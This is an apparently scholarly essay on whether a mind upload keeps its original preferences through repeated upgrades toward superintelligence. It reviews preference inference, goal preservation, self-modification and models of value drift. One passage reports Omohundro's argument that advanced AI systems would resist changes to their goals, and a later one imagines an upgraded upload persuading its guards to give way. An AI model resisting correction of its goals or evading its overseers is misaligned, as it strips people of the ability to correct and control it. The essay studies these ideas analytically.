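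One can always make the theory fit by describing the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is worse than just getting nothing, so perhaps these are two outcomes with different utilities. But with enough such distinctions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A participant in the LessWrong discussion about whims noted that one could build a perfect imitation of a human as a utility maximiser, if necessary by putting a complete scan of the human inside it. Its utility function would then amount to a record of what the person does, including their mistakes.

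### Why behaviour is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what an observer could learn about the preferences of an agent that may be irrational in unknown ways. It divides the agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what the agent does in every situation. Forgetfulness, bias and poor reasoning belong to the planner. The observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and has to work out the reward function from it.

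Suppose that an upload has a free evening, can either phone its sister or watch a film, and phones its sister. At least three descriptions fit:

| Planner | Reward for phoning | Reward for the film | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: does whatever has the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Phones |
| Anti-rational: does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Phones |
| Indifferent: phones whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Phones |

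On the first description, the upload would rather talk to its sister than watch a film. On the second, it would rather watch the film but perversely phones her instead. On the third, it wants nothing and phones her by reflex.

The same can be done with any agent, however complicated. For any planner p, there is a negative planner, −p, that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Giving the negative planner the opposite rewards therefore reverses everything twice:

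(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and follows the policy. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, since the observer already knows everything the agent would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't lead to a sensible one or rule out the anti-rational upload, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The indifferent planner is just the policy with a few symbols added, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The anti-rational version of any explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original.

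The sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can influence how much they will pay for things. A full account of the person's planner would have to include the strength of this effect for chocolate and, separately, for wine.

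Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the simple explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they can only conjecture that the sensible one is longer. Their evidence is that judgments of irrationality vary between cultures, and even within the same person on different occasions, and that thousands of years of thought about rationality haven't produced a simple rule. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might rule out the upload with no wants, but it still couldn't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

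The choice of explanation matters a great deal because people want to know someone's preferences partly in order to help them. A helper who accepted the first description of the upload would get it a better phone, while one who accepted the second would cut the line. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that if a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its losses under some reward function are at least half the largest possible. In physics, one can use either of two theories that make identical predictions in all circumstances. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts preferences with such a case, in which no data could ever distinguish general relativity from a rival theory.

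Making an upload more intelligent means giving it a better planner and leaving its rewards alone. Whether a change does this depends on which description of its original planner and rewards was right. Nobody would mistake a loving brother for a hateful one who consistently acts against his own goals, but subtler cases could easily fool people. Take an upload that usually gives way to its friends in arguments. An upgrade that makes it more assertive helps it get what it wants if it gives way out of timidity, but changes what it wants if it gives way because it cares more about its friends' enjoyment than about winning.

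Identical behaviour before and after an upgrade doesn't prove that a preference has survived. Suppose an upload wants to phone its sister twice a week but forgets half the time, so it calls once a week. The upgrade gives it a perfect memory but also makes it less fond of her, so it now wants to call once a week, and does. Its behaviour hasn't changed, but if its fondness had survived, it would now call twice a week. Any upgrade worth making will also change some behaviour, and engineers will have to decide whether each change comes from better planning or different wants.

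None of this makes preferences unknowable. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. One might be that an action was probably a mistake if the person regrets it as soon as they notice it. The result also covers only behaviour, but engineers running an upload could look inside it. They could presumably find out whether it thinks about its sister before phoning or phones by reflex. But they would still need a normative assumption to decide which of its internal processes count as wanting something.

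### Building a preference out of smaller ones

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a person's preference from what goes on in their head. He thought it had at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to safe AI. He aimed to produce a single utility function for a given person at a given time. He wanted a utility function because agents with one seem much less likely to change their goals when they modify themselves.

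Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. When someone thinks that they would rather be rich than poor, they compare two imagined situations that differ in one respect, without thinking about the rest of the world. Armstrong proposed treating such comparisons, made in people's own mental models, as their basic preferences. He acknowledged that this is a normative assumption and that no fact about nature requires anyone to adopt it.

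The procedure would collect partial preferences through short hypothetical questions, since longer ones might create new preferences. It would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, group similar ones together, extend them to cover more situations and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, would raise or lower the weights of the others. Armstrong thought that contradictions would mostly end in compromise. For instance, an altruist with murderous impulses could do charity work and play violent games online. The procedure would discard preferences that depend on false beliefs. If someone wanted to date a particular person only because they expected it to make them happy, and it wouldn't, they would lose that preference.

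If the procedure worked, engineers could apply it to an upload before and after an upgrade and compare the two utility functions. But they would first have to find whatever in the upload's brain stands for "I" and "rich", and then find it again in the upgraded brain, where it might have a different form. One reader, who valued the existence of happy conscious experiences, asked how the procedure could extend that value to all possible physical systems when nobody can tell which of them are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. He thought the problem belonged to an earlier step, working out what the symbols in a person's head refer to.

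Another reader pointed out that once someone has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong replied that people have no consistent preferences to find, so the AI should look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. He expected different versions of the procedure to give different utility functions, and hoped that all of them would avoid disasters. A world that was best by one of these functions might still be very good by another. This standard is less strict than Nesov's.

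Armstrong's agenda is weakest in unfamiliar situations. He wanted to give less weight to people's answers about extreme cases, such as what they would do if plants were conscious, because their ordinary concepts may not apply there. This is sensible for humans, who will probably never face a case like that, but a superintelligent upload might spend most of its time in situations that the original person would have found extreme. Armstrong also left open how to accommodate people who want their values to keep developing.

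Later work has made the most progress on unfamiliar situations. A follow-up to the agenda, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the procedure to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Armstrong then turned to the more general question of extending a concept beyond the cases it came from, which he calls concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, gives death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it, and the definition had to change. Uploads would separate the old signs of death further. If someone deletes a running upload and restores a backup made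 the day before, it isn't obvious whether anyone has died.

Concept extrapolation means extending concepts rather than imagining an idealised version of a person, so it avoids the difficulties with ideal selves. Extending a concept sometimes goes well. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong mentions how the statement that all men are created equal led to votes for women, which its writers hadn't intended. But some concepts have more than one successor. The old idea of heat and cold led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the study of how warm things feel.

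Experiments have so far used very simple tasks. In one, a program learned from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The words and faces always matched, so either could have been what the program was supposed to look for. When it was later given pictures in which they didn't match, it had to produce both candidates. Another test uses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Programs trained on it tend to run to the right even when the coin is somewhere else. *CoinRun* (2023) presents an algorithm that generalises successfully in this one environment, and describes the result as a first step.

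As in de Blanc's corridor, new experience can separate two things that an upload had always found together, but that experience can't settle which of them the upload cared about. In the picture task, a person can look at the two candidates and choose. Choosing correctly for an upload would require already knowing its preference, unless the original could be asked and had an answer. Armstrong said in the interview that no theory shows that extending human values must succeed or that it must fail, and he thinks the question is mainly experimental.

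### Goals that are already written down

There is much more theory about how an agent can keep a goal it already has in explicit form. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that most advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from change. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy books, which is terrible by the present agent's standard, so the present agent will go to great lengths to prevent the alteration. Bostrom, who credits Omohundro with the underlying idea, calls this motive goal-content integrity. It covers only final goals, since any sensible agent will change its plans as it learns.

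The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Tom Everitt and colleagues examined this assumption in "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (2016). Suppose that an agent wants to preserve books, and that it will save 100 of them if it keeps this goal. It could instead adopt a new goal by which every outcome is worth 1,000, and then it would sit idle and only 10 books would survive. The result depends on how it evaluates the choice:

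| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present goal, allowing for how the switch would change its behaviour | 100 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| By its present goal, but assuming it will go on behaving as before | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |

Everitt and colleagues proved that agents of the first type make only modifications that are harmless by their present goal. The proof applies to ideal agents that foresee the effects of every modification. (Agents that modify themselves imperfectly are another matter.)

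An agent may also have trouble trusting a more intelligent successor that has exactly the same goal. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle". Their agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system of mathematics, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check all the successor's actions beforehand, because a more intelligent successor will think of actions that the agent hasn't. So it has to reason more generally that the successor will act only on what the system proves, that whatever the system proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

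The agent can't prove the middle step. Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can also prove S. A consistent system can't prove that 0 equals 1, so it can't prove "if this system proves that 0 equals 1, then 0 equals 1". It therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. The agent could approve a successor that relies on a weaker system, but that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions, and later researchers have studied agents that rely on probabilities instead of proofs.

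These results don't solve the problem of upgrading an upload. Everitt's ideal agent can calculate the value of any future, however strange, with a function that stays the same throughout, but an upload has no such function. It would have to imagine the future and judge it by how it felt, using the same brain the engineers proposed to change. If it felt uneasy, it might not know whether it had noticed a threat to something it valued or was only nervous about the operation.

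Bostrom uses parenthood to show how people differ from these agents. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. An agent that protected its final goals would seem to have reason not to have the child. Bostrom suggests that the person may already have a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in this way, or of having the experiences of a parent. One could check this in an agent whose goals were written down, but nobody can say with any confidence whether becoming a parent changes what a person ultimately wants or fulfils it.

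The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to uploads either. People don't wait for a mathematical proof before they act, so the obstacle is no evidence that uploads' preferences will drift, and removing it wouldn't help preserve them. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats reasoning about more intelligent successors and specifying values as separate problems. A complete solution to the first would let an agent pass on whatever goal it had, but for an upload, someone would still have to work out what that goal was and write it down.

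### Whether preference is the right thing to preserve

Some critics think a theory of preference would describe the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values. Suppose a woman keeps a friend's secret. A ranking of outcomes would show that she prefers to keep it, but not whether her motive is loyalty or fear of being caught. Both motives lead to the same choice while the friend is alive and likely to find out, but they may lead to different choices after the friend dies. An upgrade could therefore preserve every preference engineers had recorded and still replace loyalty with fear.

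Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Someone choosing between careers in medicine and music may find neither better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra thousand dollars a year for the doctor should settle the matter, but for most people it wouldn't. Such preferences violate the completeness axiom of utility theory, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to obey the theory's axioms. If they are right, an upload that emerged from an upgrade with a complete and consistent ranking of all possible lives might have acquired preferences that the original never had. It might also have lost the sense that some choices involve a real sacrifice whichever option it picks.

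Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. A superintelligent upload in charge of a hospital would then have to meet the standards for running hospitals. This would protect its patients without anyone having to know its full preference. But the upload could meet all the standards and no longer love its family, and a person thinking of being uploaded and upgraded would presumably want to know that.

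Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object to the idea that preferences are fixed and only need to be measured. They review research suggesting that people have several layers of preference, including momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and abstract values, and that all of these can change. People often come to like an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. How people are asked what they want can also affect their answers. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent.

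With an upload, engineers could reduce this last problem by asking a fresh copy each question, so that no earlier question influenced the answer. But if the answers still varied with the wording, the engineers wouldn't know which wording revealed what the upload really wanted.

Kanwal and Tran discuss how AI systems influence people, such as YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend. They suggest that designers should try to govern how preferences develop rather than aim at fixed preferences. The development should be coherent, based on accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation. It should also give people more control over their lives, and they should endorse it on reflection. For an upload, conditions on how its preference may change would replace Nesov's demand that its exact preference stay the same. This would suit people who think they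 have no exact preference.

However, engineers couldn't apply these conditions without answering many of the same questions. To decide whether an upload's preferences were developing coherently, they would have to identify those preferences at each stage in a brain whose structure kept changing. They would also have to distinguish an upload that endorsed a change on reflection from one that had lost some of its ability to reflect because of the upgrade. The layers might help a little, since a change in an upload's momentary wants matters less than a change in its values. But a father's love for his children is a daily want, a part of who he is and one of the things he values most, and it isn't clear how much that love could change before he had lost it.

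## How small changes add up over many upgrades

If an upgrade weakened a father's love for his children by one per cent, neither he nor the children would probably notice. But reaching superintelligence through small upgrades would take many of them, and the final upload might differ greatly from the original even if no single upgrade did much harm.

Nesov expected this because a changed upload judges later upgrades by its changed preference, and so has no reason to undo the change. An upload could repair some of the damage if it wished that it loved its family more, as some people do. But that wish is also part of its present preference, and an upgrade could weaken it along with the love.

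So an upload whose preferences have changed probably won't change them back on purpose. How far they end up from the original preferences then depends on how the accidental shifts combine.

### Random drift, steady drift and a restoring force

Suppose we could measure the distance between an upload's preference and the original's, and that every upgrade shifts the preference by one unit. If each shift goes in a random direction, unrelated to the earlier ones, the typical distance (the square root of the average squared distance) after n upgrades is √n units. If all the shifts go in the same direction, the distance is n units. Now suppose that a restoring force also removes a tenth of the accumulated distance before each upgrade. The table compares these cases.

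| Upgrades | Random drift | Steady drift | Random drift with restoring force | Steady drift with restoring force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.3 | 10 |

Without a restoring force, the upload's preferences can drift indefinitely far from where they started. Even a weak restoring force keeps typical random drift below 2.3 units and steady drift at or below 10 units.

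Random shifts in an upload's preferences would rarely cancel out. Steps back and forth along a line often do, because half of them lead towards the start. But a preference as detailed as Nesov thought could change in thousands of independent ways, so a random shift would be almost at right angles to the path back. By Pythagoras's theorem, an upload 5 units from the original that moves 1 unit at right angles ends up √26, or about 5.1, units away. To bring it closer, a shift would have to strengthen its love of its family, its honesty and its taste in music all at once, each by roughly the right amount. So Nesov was right that random drift wouldn't repair itself, but the upload would move away from the original more slowly over time. The first hundred upgrades would take it about 10 units away, and the next hundred would add only about 4.

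Steady drift is much worse, and some upgrades would probably cause it. Engineers who keep the copy with the highest test score will select for the same side effects every time. An upload's surroundings can also push its preferences in one direction for years. One person who lives near San Francisco wrote that they had come to care less about extreme inequality just from seeing it so often, without ever thinking it through.

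Competition could have the same effect. *A world of competing human emulations*, a LessWrong post, argues that the best way to get an AI that shares a person's goals may be to emulate that person. A reader asked which would win, an organisation that uses only human uploads or one that builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory, split into several personas and merge again, even if the results are no longer recognisably human. The author replied that regulators might ban reckless modifications, or that uploads might find ways to improve themselves with almost no change to their values. If neither happened, every round of competition would favour whoever gave up a little more of their humanity, so the drift would be far from random.

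### What could pull an upload back

A restoring force has to come from something that still reflects what the original wanted. In human societies, children provide one. A strict sect may teach its members to despise comfort and distrust affection, but their babies will still like sweet things and cling to their parents. However far the culture drifts, each generation inherits roughly the same genes as the last, so the sect has to start teaching all over again. Each upgrade to an upload, by contrast, begins with the result of the one before, unless someone goes back to a backup.

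The upload might also be attached to its original. *A world of competing human emulations* states confidently that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from, and its author feels protective towards their own self of ten or fifteen years ago. But the paper predicts that an emulation would drift away unless somebody prevented it. The emulation would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding what they wanted. A reader could easily imagine being horrified by their own future self after hundreds of years of drift, and no longer considering it the same person.

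Attachment to the original could still do a great deal to preserve the original's preferences if it took the form of a commitment to carrying out the original's wishes. A good executor doesn't have to like donkeys to give a dead woman's money to a donkey sanctuary. Damage to the other values of an upload with that kind of commitment would matter less, because the upload would have a reason to find out what it had lost and restore it. Nesov seems to overlook this possibility. But it depends entirely on the commitment surviving every upgrade. A slightly less committed upload might take slightly less care over the next upgrade, which could weaken the commitment further.

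Engineers could also rely on stored copies. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, concludes that institutions run by AI could probably hold on to the same values for millions of years if their founders wanted them to. One reason is that computers can store information almost perfectly. If engineers keep many copies of a file and correct each one to match the majority, the chance that random damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. They could therefore keep a scan of the original mind intact for longer than the human species has existed.

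A redesigned mind could read the same file differently even if the file stayed intact. Suppose the original leaves a letter asking later versions to put its children before everything else. After thirty upgrades, the upload still has the whole letter and understands every word, but now finds it touching and a little childish. Error correction would not prevent this change, because the letter was stored and the upload was run without error. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same distinction, noting that AI systems have to learn in order to act in the world, and that learning may sometimes change their goals if those goals are mixed in with the rest of their thinking, as human values seem to be.

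One proposed remedy is to store the mind itself and consult it later. Written records preserve too little for this. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology, but an institution could start a fresh copy of a stored mind and describe the situation to it. The copy would have had no earlier chance to drift. Because the way a question is presented can affect the answer, the institution could start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. It could also regularly reset the minds that do its everyday work. This would be a true restoring force because each reset returns them to the same point.

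Voting among copies would help mainly against random drift. Suppose each of eleven copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of having drifted on some question. The probability that a majority have drifted is about 0.03 per cent. But if the same faulty upgrade made them all drift, they would vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

The optimism of *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't apply to upgraded uploads, because it concerns minds of roughly human intelligence, which the paper considers sufficient to run a stable institution. Such an institution could reset its workers every morning and lose only what they had learned since the last reset. Resetting an upgraded upload to the original would also undo the upgrade. If the engineers kept the upgrade and asked the original to judge it, the original would have to assess a mind it might not be able to follow, and its verdict would matter only if someone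 could enforce it. An extremely cautious institution could also try to avoid drift by banning troublesome arguments, or by halting progress in philosophy and technology altogether, but this would defeat the purpose of upgrading a mind to superintelligence. *AGI and Lock-in* also warns that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems.

### Agreeing to one more upgrade

An upload might see the danger and decide in advance how much change to accept. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) explains why this may not work. In its example, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi would never take a pill that turned him into a murderer, but a man with 99 per cent of his pacifism isn't going to kill anyone, and he could give the money to charity. He decides he can safely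 take five pills.

However, the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of Gandhi's pacifism. Going down to 90 per cent seems as acceptable to him as going down to 95 per cent did to the original Gandhi, so he takes five more. If every later Gandhi reasons the same way, and each pill removes 1 per cent of the original reluctance, then after a hundred pills he has $100 million and no objection to murder. Each of these men chose reasonably by his own standard.

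An upload would be accepting changes to its values in return for intelligence, not money. It would be worse off than Gandhi in one way, because he knows exactly what each pill does, while the upload might think it had kept to its limit of 5 per cent after upgrades that had really changed it by 20 per cent. But it might be better off in another way, because some of the shifts caused by upgrades would be random, whereas every pill pushes Gandhi in the same direction.

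Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to set a limit while he still wants one. He could swear an oath to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on a choice that stands out from the others. For example, when Alexander plays a computer game the night before work, another ten minutes seems harmless at midnight and just as harmless at 12:10. Midnight is a better limit because it stands out, so he can tell himself that if he ignores it he will probably play all night. A limit of seven upgrades might seem as arbitrary as 12:10 to the seventh version of an upload.

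A reader of the post suggested that Gandhi should consider the whole slope before taking the first pill. If he can see that one pill will lead to a hundred, then agreeing to one means agreeing to all of them, much as some alcoholics believe they can never have just one drink. Refusing the first pill would keep him safe, but he would give up the $5 million he could have had if he were able to stop at five.

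A fence also needs guards who can resist the person it restrains. Parfit's Russian nobleman relied on his wife to refuse him in middle age, when he was no cleverer than before. An upload several times as intelligent as its guards might persuade them to give way, or find a way to get what it wanted without them. So the fence would have to stand where the guards could still defend it, which may mean stopping the upgrades well before superintelligence.

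Gandhi's choices go wrong because his values change, but an agent can also damage itself by choosing slightly badly. Everitt and colleagues proved that an ideal agent judging the future by its present goal makes only harmless changes to itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied an agent that is not quite ideal. At each step, their agent decides both what to do and which rule it will use to make its next decision. It receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step. Each step of delay multiplies the present value of a unit by γ, a number below 1, so the most the agent can expect in total is 1/(1 − γ).

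Suppose that the agent's choices at the start cost it at most a small amount ε, compared with the best it could do. Tětek and colleagues proved that by step t it may have changed itself so much that its expected loss from then on is as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

This happens because a loss at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) times as much at the start. A disaster far enough in the future hardly affects the agent's assessment today, so even an agent allowed only a tiny error can cause one. For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the agent can expect at most 10 units and initially loses no more than a thousandth of that. The possible loss grows to 0.24 by step 31 and 1.9 by step 51, and reaches the full 10 at step 67. The possible loss grows more slowly if the agent cares more about the future. If γ is 0.99, with the same initial limit of a thousandth of the maximum,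 total loss becomes possible only at step 689.

Other imperfections turned out to be less dangerous. If the agent always makes the best choice for its goal but the goal is slightly wrong, the loss doesn't grow over time. With γ at 0.9 and an error of up to 0.01 in how the agent values each step, its expected loss is at most 0.2 units. The agent protects its goal perfectly, so the goal never gets worse. The same holds for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs. A small error that never changes is much better than a series of new ones, which fits Nesov's view that once drift has begun, the best remaining hope is for some version to stop and secure its preference as soon as possible.

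Tětek and colleagues calculated a worst case, and they stress that real agents need not do so badly. They also assumed that the agent can change itself freely and that nobody outside ever corrects it. People who run uploads could limit such changes and correct mistakes. But an upload would certainly make imperfect choices, and most people care less about the distant future than about next week, so it can't rely on Everitt's proof that self-modification is safe.

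### The race between capability and drift

Upgrades may eventually make an upload intelligent enough to work out how to improve itself without further drift. If this happens before its preferences have drifted far, it may still want nearly the same things as the original.

Suppose that an upload needs four times its original capability to preserve its values, and that each upgrade causes drift proportional to the gain. A 10 per cent upgrade shifts its preference by 0.1 units, and a 50 per cent upgrade shifts it by 0.5. The gains compound, so 10 per cent upgrades reach the goal after 15 steps, because 1.1^15 is about 4.2. The totals for random drift are typical distances.

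| Gain per upgrade | Upgrades needed | Shift per upgrade | Total if drift is random | Total if drift is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 140 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 15 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller steps reduce random drift much more than steady drift. Going from 50 to 10 per cent upgrades cuts random drift by more than half, and engineers could in principle make it as small as they liked by taking tiny steps. The same change cuts steady drift by only a quarter, and the total never drops below about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), however small the steps are. Real upgrades would probably cause both kinds. Very small steps would leave the steady part, and to reduce that, engineers would have to find its cause and change their method.

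These results assume that a smaller upgrade does proportionally less harm. But any upgrade, however small, might require engineers to retrain the same part of the brain and shift the upload's preference by 0.1. Four large upgrades would then produce a random drift of 0.2 or a steady drift of 0.4. Fifteen small ones would produce 0.39 or 1.5, so small steps would be worse. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

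The model's units are also made up. Claiming that an upload's preference has shifted by 0.1 would require a theory that could compare two preferences and also measure how far apart they are, which is more than Nesov asked for. The theory would need a way to determine, for instance, whether losing interest in music is a bigger change than becoming a little less honest. "Four times the capability" has no clear meaning either, since intelligence tests rank people and don't show that one person is twice as intelligent as another. The model can show how step size and the pattern of drift affect the outcome, but not whether a real upload would win the race.

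The upload might also never reach the end point. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of upgrading uploads pointed out that an upgrade can increase someone's raw ability without making them more reflective. Protecting one's values probably takes patience, self-knowledge and a willingness to doubt oneself. Engineers who selected uploads for solving hard problems quickly might produce brilliant minds that had never seriously asked whether they still wanted the right things.

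Even an upload that completed its upgrades could preserve only the preferences it had by then. It would restore the original person's preferences only if it still wanted to. So an upload has to become capable of undoing its drift before it stops caring about doing so. If it succeeds in time, the damage may be temporary, since a superintelligence with a perfect scan of the original might be able to repair changes that earlier engineers couldn't detect.

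### Spacing upgrades and stopping early

A contributor to LessWrong suggested leaving a long time between rounds of selection so that each improved generation of uploads could look for a safer way to produce the next. Waiting wouldn't undo earlier drift, but it could reduce later drift. Suppose the first 10 per cent upgrade causes a shift of 0.1, and each generation finds a way to make the next shift a fifth smaller. After fifteen upgrades, steady drift would total 0.48 instead of 1.5, and random drift would be about 0.17 instead of 0.39. To do this, each generation would have to know which changes cause drift, so it would need at least part of a theory of preference.

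Long gaps between upgrades would take little time in the outside world. An upload running at a thousand times human speed could spend ten years studying each upgrade, and all fifteen gaps would be over in about 55 days. But the upload would have lived through 150 years. Its values might change considerably in that time even without any upgrades, especially if its only company was a few other uploads. *A world of competing human emulations* grants that an upload running ten thousand times faster than everything else might go insane. Engineers could reduce these risks by letting an upload work for a few years and then upgrading a copy saved before that work began. The copy would have to learn the results of the research, but it wouldn't have lived through those years.

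The same contributor also suggested stopping after a few rounds, when the uploads would be slightly more intelligent than any human and still have values close to their originals'. They could then work on Friendly AI instead of upgrading further. In the model, three 10 per cent upgrades would raise capability by a third and cause drift of about 0.17 if it is random or 0.3 if it is steady. This looks like the best compromise if a small gain in intelligence would make a large difference to the research. But if only a mind far beyond human intelligence could discover the theory of preference, stopping early would leave no one able to discover it.

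People might also fail to stop. By the third upgrade, the upload deciding whether to have a fourth would no longer be the one that made the plan, which is the same problem Gandhi faces. A cautious project might also lose to one that didn't wait, so everyone able to upgrade uploads would have to agree to the same limits. The contributor therefore thought the technology would be safer if it were strictly regulated or controlled by a monopoly. Others would object that this gives great power to whoever controls it.

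Such a project might not attract cautious people. The earliest uploads would probably have volunteered for a procedure that destroyed their brains and might not work. If they then bred better versions of themselves by trial and error, they would have to accept creating many copies with damaged minds. Anyone who could face all this calmly might be a poor judge of whether another upgrade was too dangerous. Whoever chose the volunteers could try to correct for this if they had enough candidates.

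### How much is lost with a small change

This matters only if a small change in preference is a serious loss, as Nesov assumed. Yudkowsky had defended a similar view a year earlier in "Value is Fragile" (2009), arguing that human values have many parts and that losing one could ruin the future. He imagined a mind with nearly all of them except our dislike of repetition. It would find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about the feeling of discovery or friendship but not about whether it had really discovered anything or had any friends. He thought more than one such loss could be fatal, but didn't claim that every one would be.

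Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely, whereas drift may only weaken it. How much the weakening matters depends on how the upload divides its resources. Suppose it gives a weight of 51 to time with its family and 49 to composing music. If every hour spent on either is worth as much as the one before, its best plan is to spend all its time with its family. A shift of two points from family to music would make it spend all its time composing instead. But if each additional hour is worth less than the last, it will want some of both. In the simplest such model, where value grows with the logarithm of the hours, the best plan divides the time in proportion to the weights. The same shift would then move only 2 per cent of its total time from family to music. If the weight on family fell to zero, however, it would spend no time with them, which in this model is infinitely bad by the original's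 standard.

Most human wants seem more like the second case. Few people would give up all their friends for more music, however much they loved music. So an upload whose values had weakened a little might build a future that the original would like very much. The danger is greater if some value disappears, or if the upload wants as much as possible of one thing. Random drift over many upgrades could eventually erase a weak value, and the upload might not notice until it had to make a decision that depended only on that value.

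In 2024, Carlsmith gave several reasons to doubt that the fragility claim applies to all small differences. He notes that "make at least one paperclip" and "make as many paperclips as possible" are different goals, but pursuing the second would satisfy the first almost immediately. People who mainly want to prevent suffering could accept a huge variety of futures. And a changed mind that still cares somewhat about what another person wants can satisfy many of that person's wishes with few resources. For example, an upload in control of a galaxy could give the original's family a wonderful life with a tiny fraction of what it has.

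Carlsmith also expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values on reflection, and he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great by his own considered standards. If so, a small change in what an upload feels drawn to might leave its exact preference unchanged. But he is talking about small variations on a human being, and a long series of upgrades might go well beyond those. He also thinks that slight differences matter more when a mind pursues its goals to an extreme. Someone who wants to raise average welfare and someone who wants to raise total welfare will agree about curing malaria, but they will disagree sharply about whether to fill space with trillions of people whose lives are barely worth living, which a superintelligence could do.

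Yudkowsky's example of boredom has also drawn objections. One critic argued that minds that have to compete in a changing world must keep learning, so those that tolerate endless repetition will lose out. Another reader argued that even without competition, a mind may seek out new experiences whatever it ultimately wants, because they often provide useful information. If this is right, upgrades are unlikely to remove curiosity, but they might still remove other traits. An upload doesn't need to love its parents or enjoy a joke to predict the world accurately, and competition might even favour one that did neither.

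If several uploads share power, they may not all lose the same values. One might stop caring about music and another about animals, and the future they build together could still contain both. Carlsmith says he hasn't seen a strong argument that sharing power helps like this. It won't help if every upload stops caring about music, which might happen even with a thousand uploads if they all receive the same upgrade.

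A partly corrupted outcome can also be better than the alternative. The contributor who proposed spacing out upgrades thought that a superintelligence designed from scratch would most likely produce either an excellent future or human extinction, while one made from an upload could easily produce something in between. Suppose the excellent future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. If a designed AI has an even chance of each, its expected value is 0.5. An upgraded upload certain to produce a future worth 0.6 would be the better choice, even though its values were certain to have drifted. These figures are invented, and someone who accepted Yudkowsky's view might replace 0.6 with 0.01. But they show that drift could be worth risking even if it were very likely.

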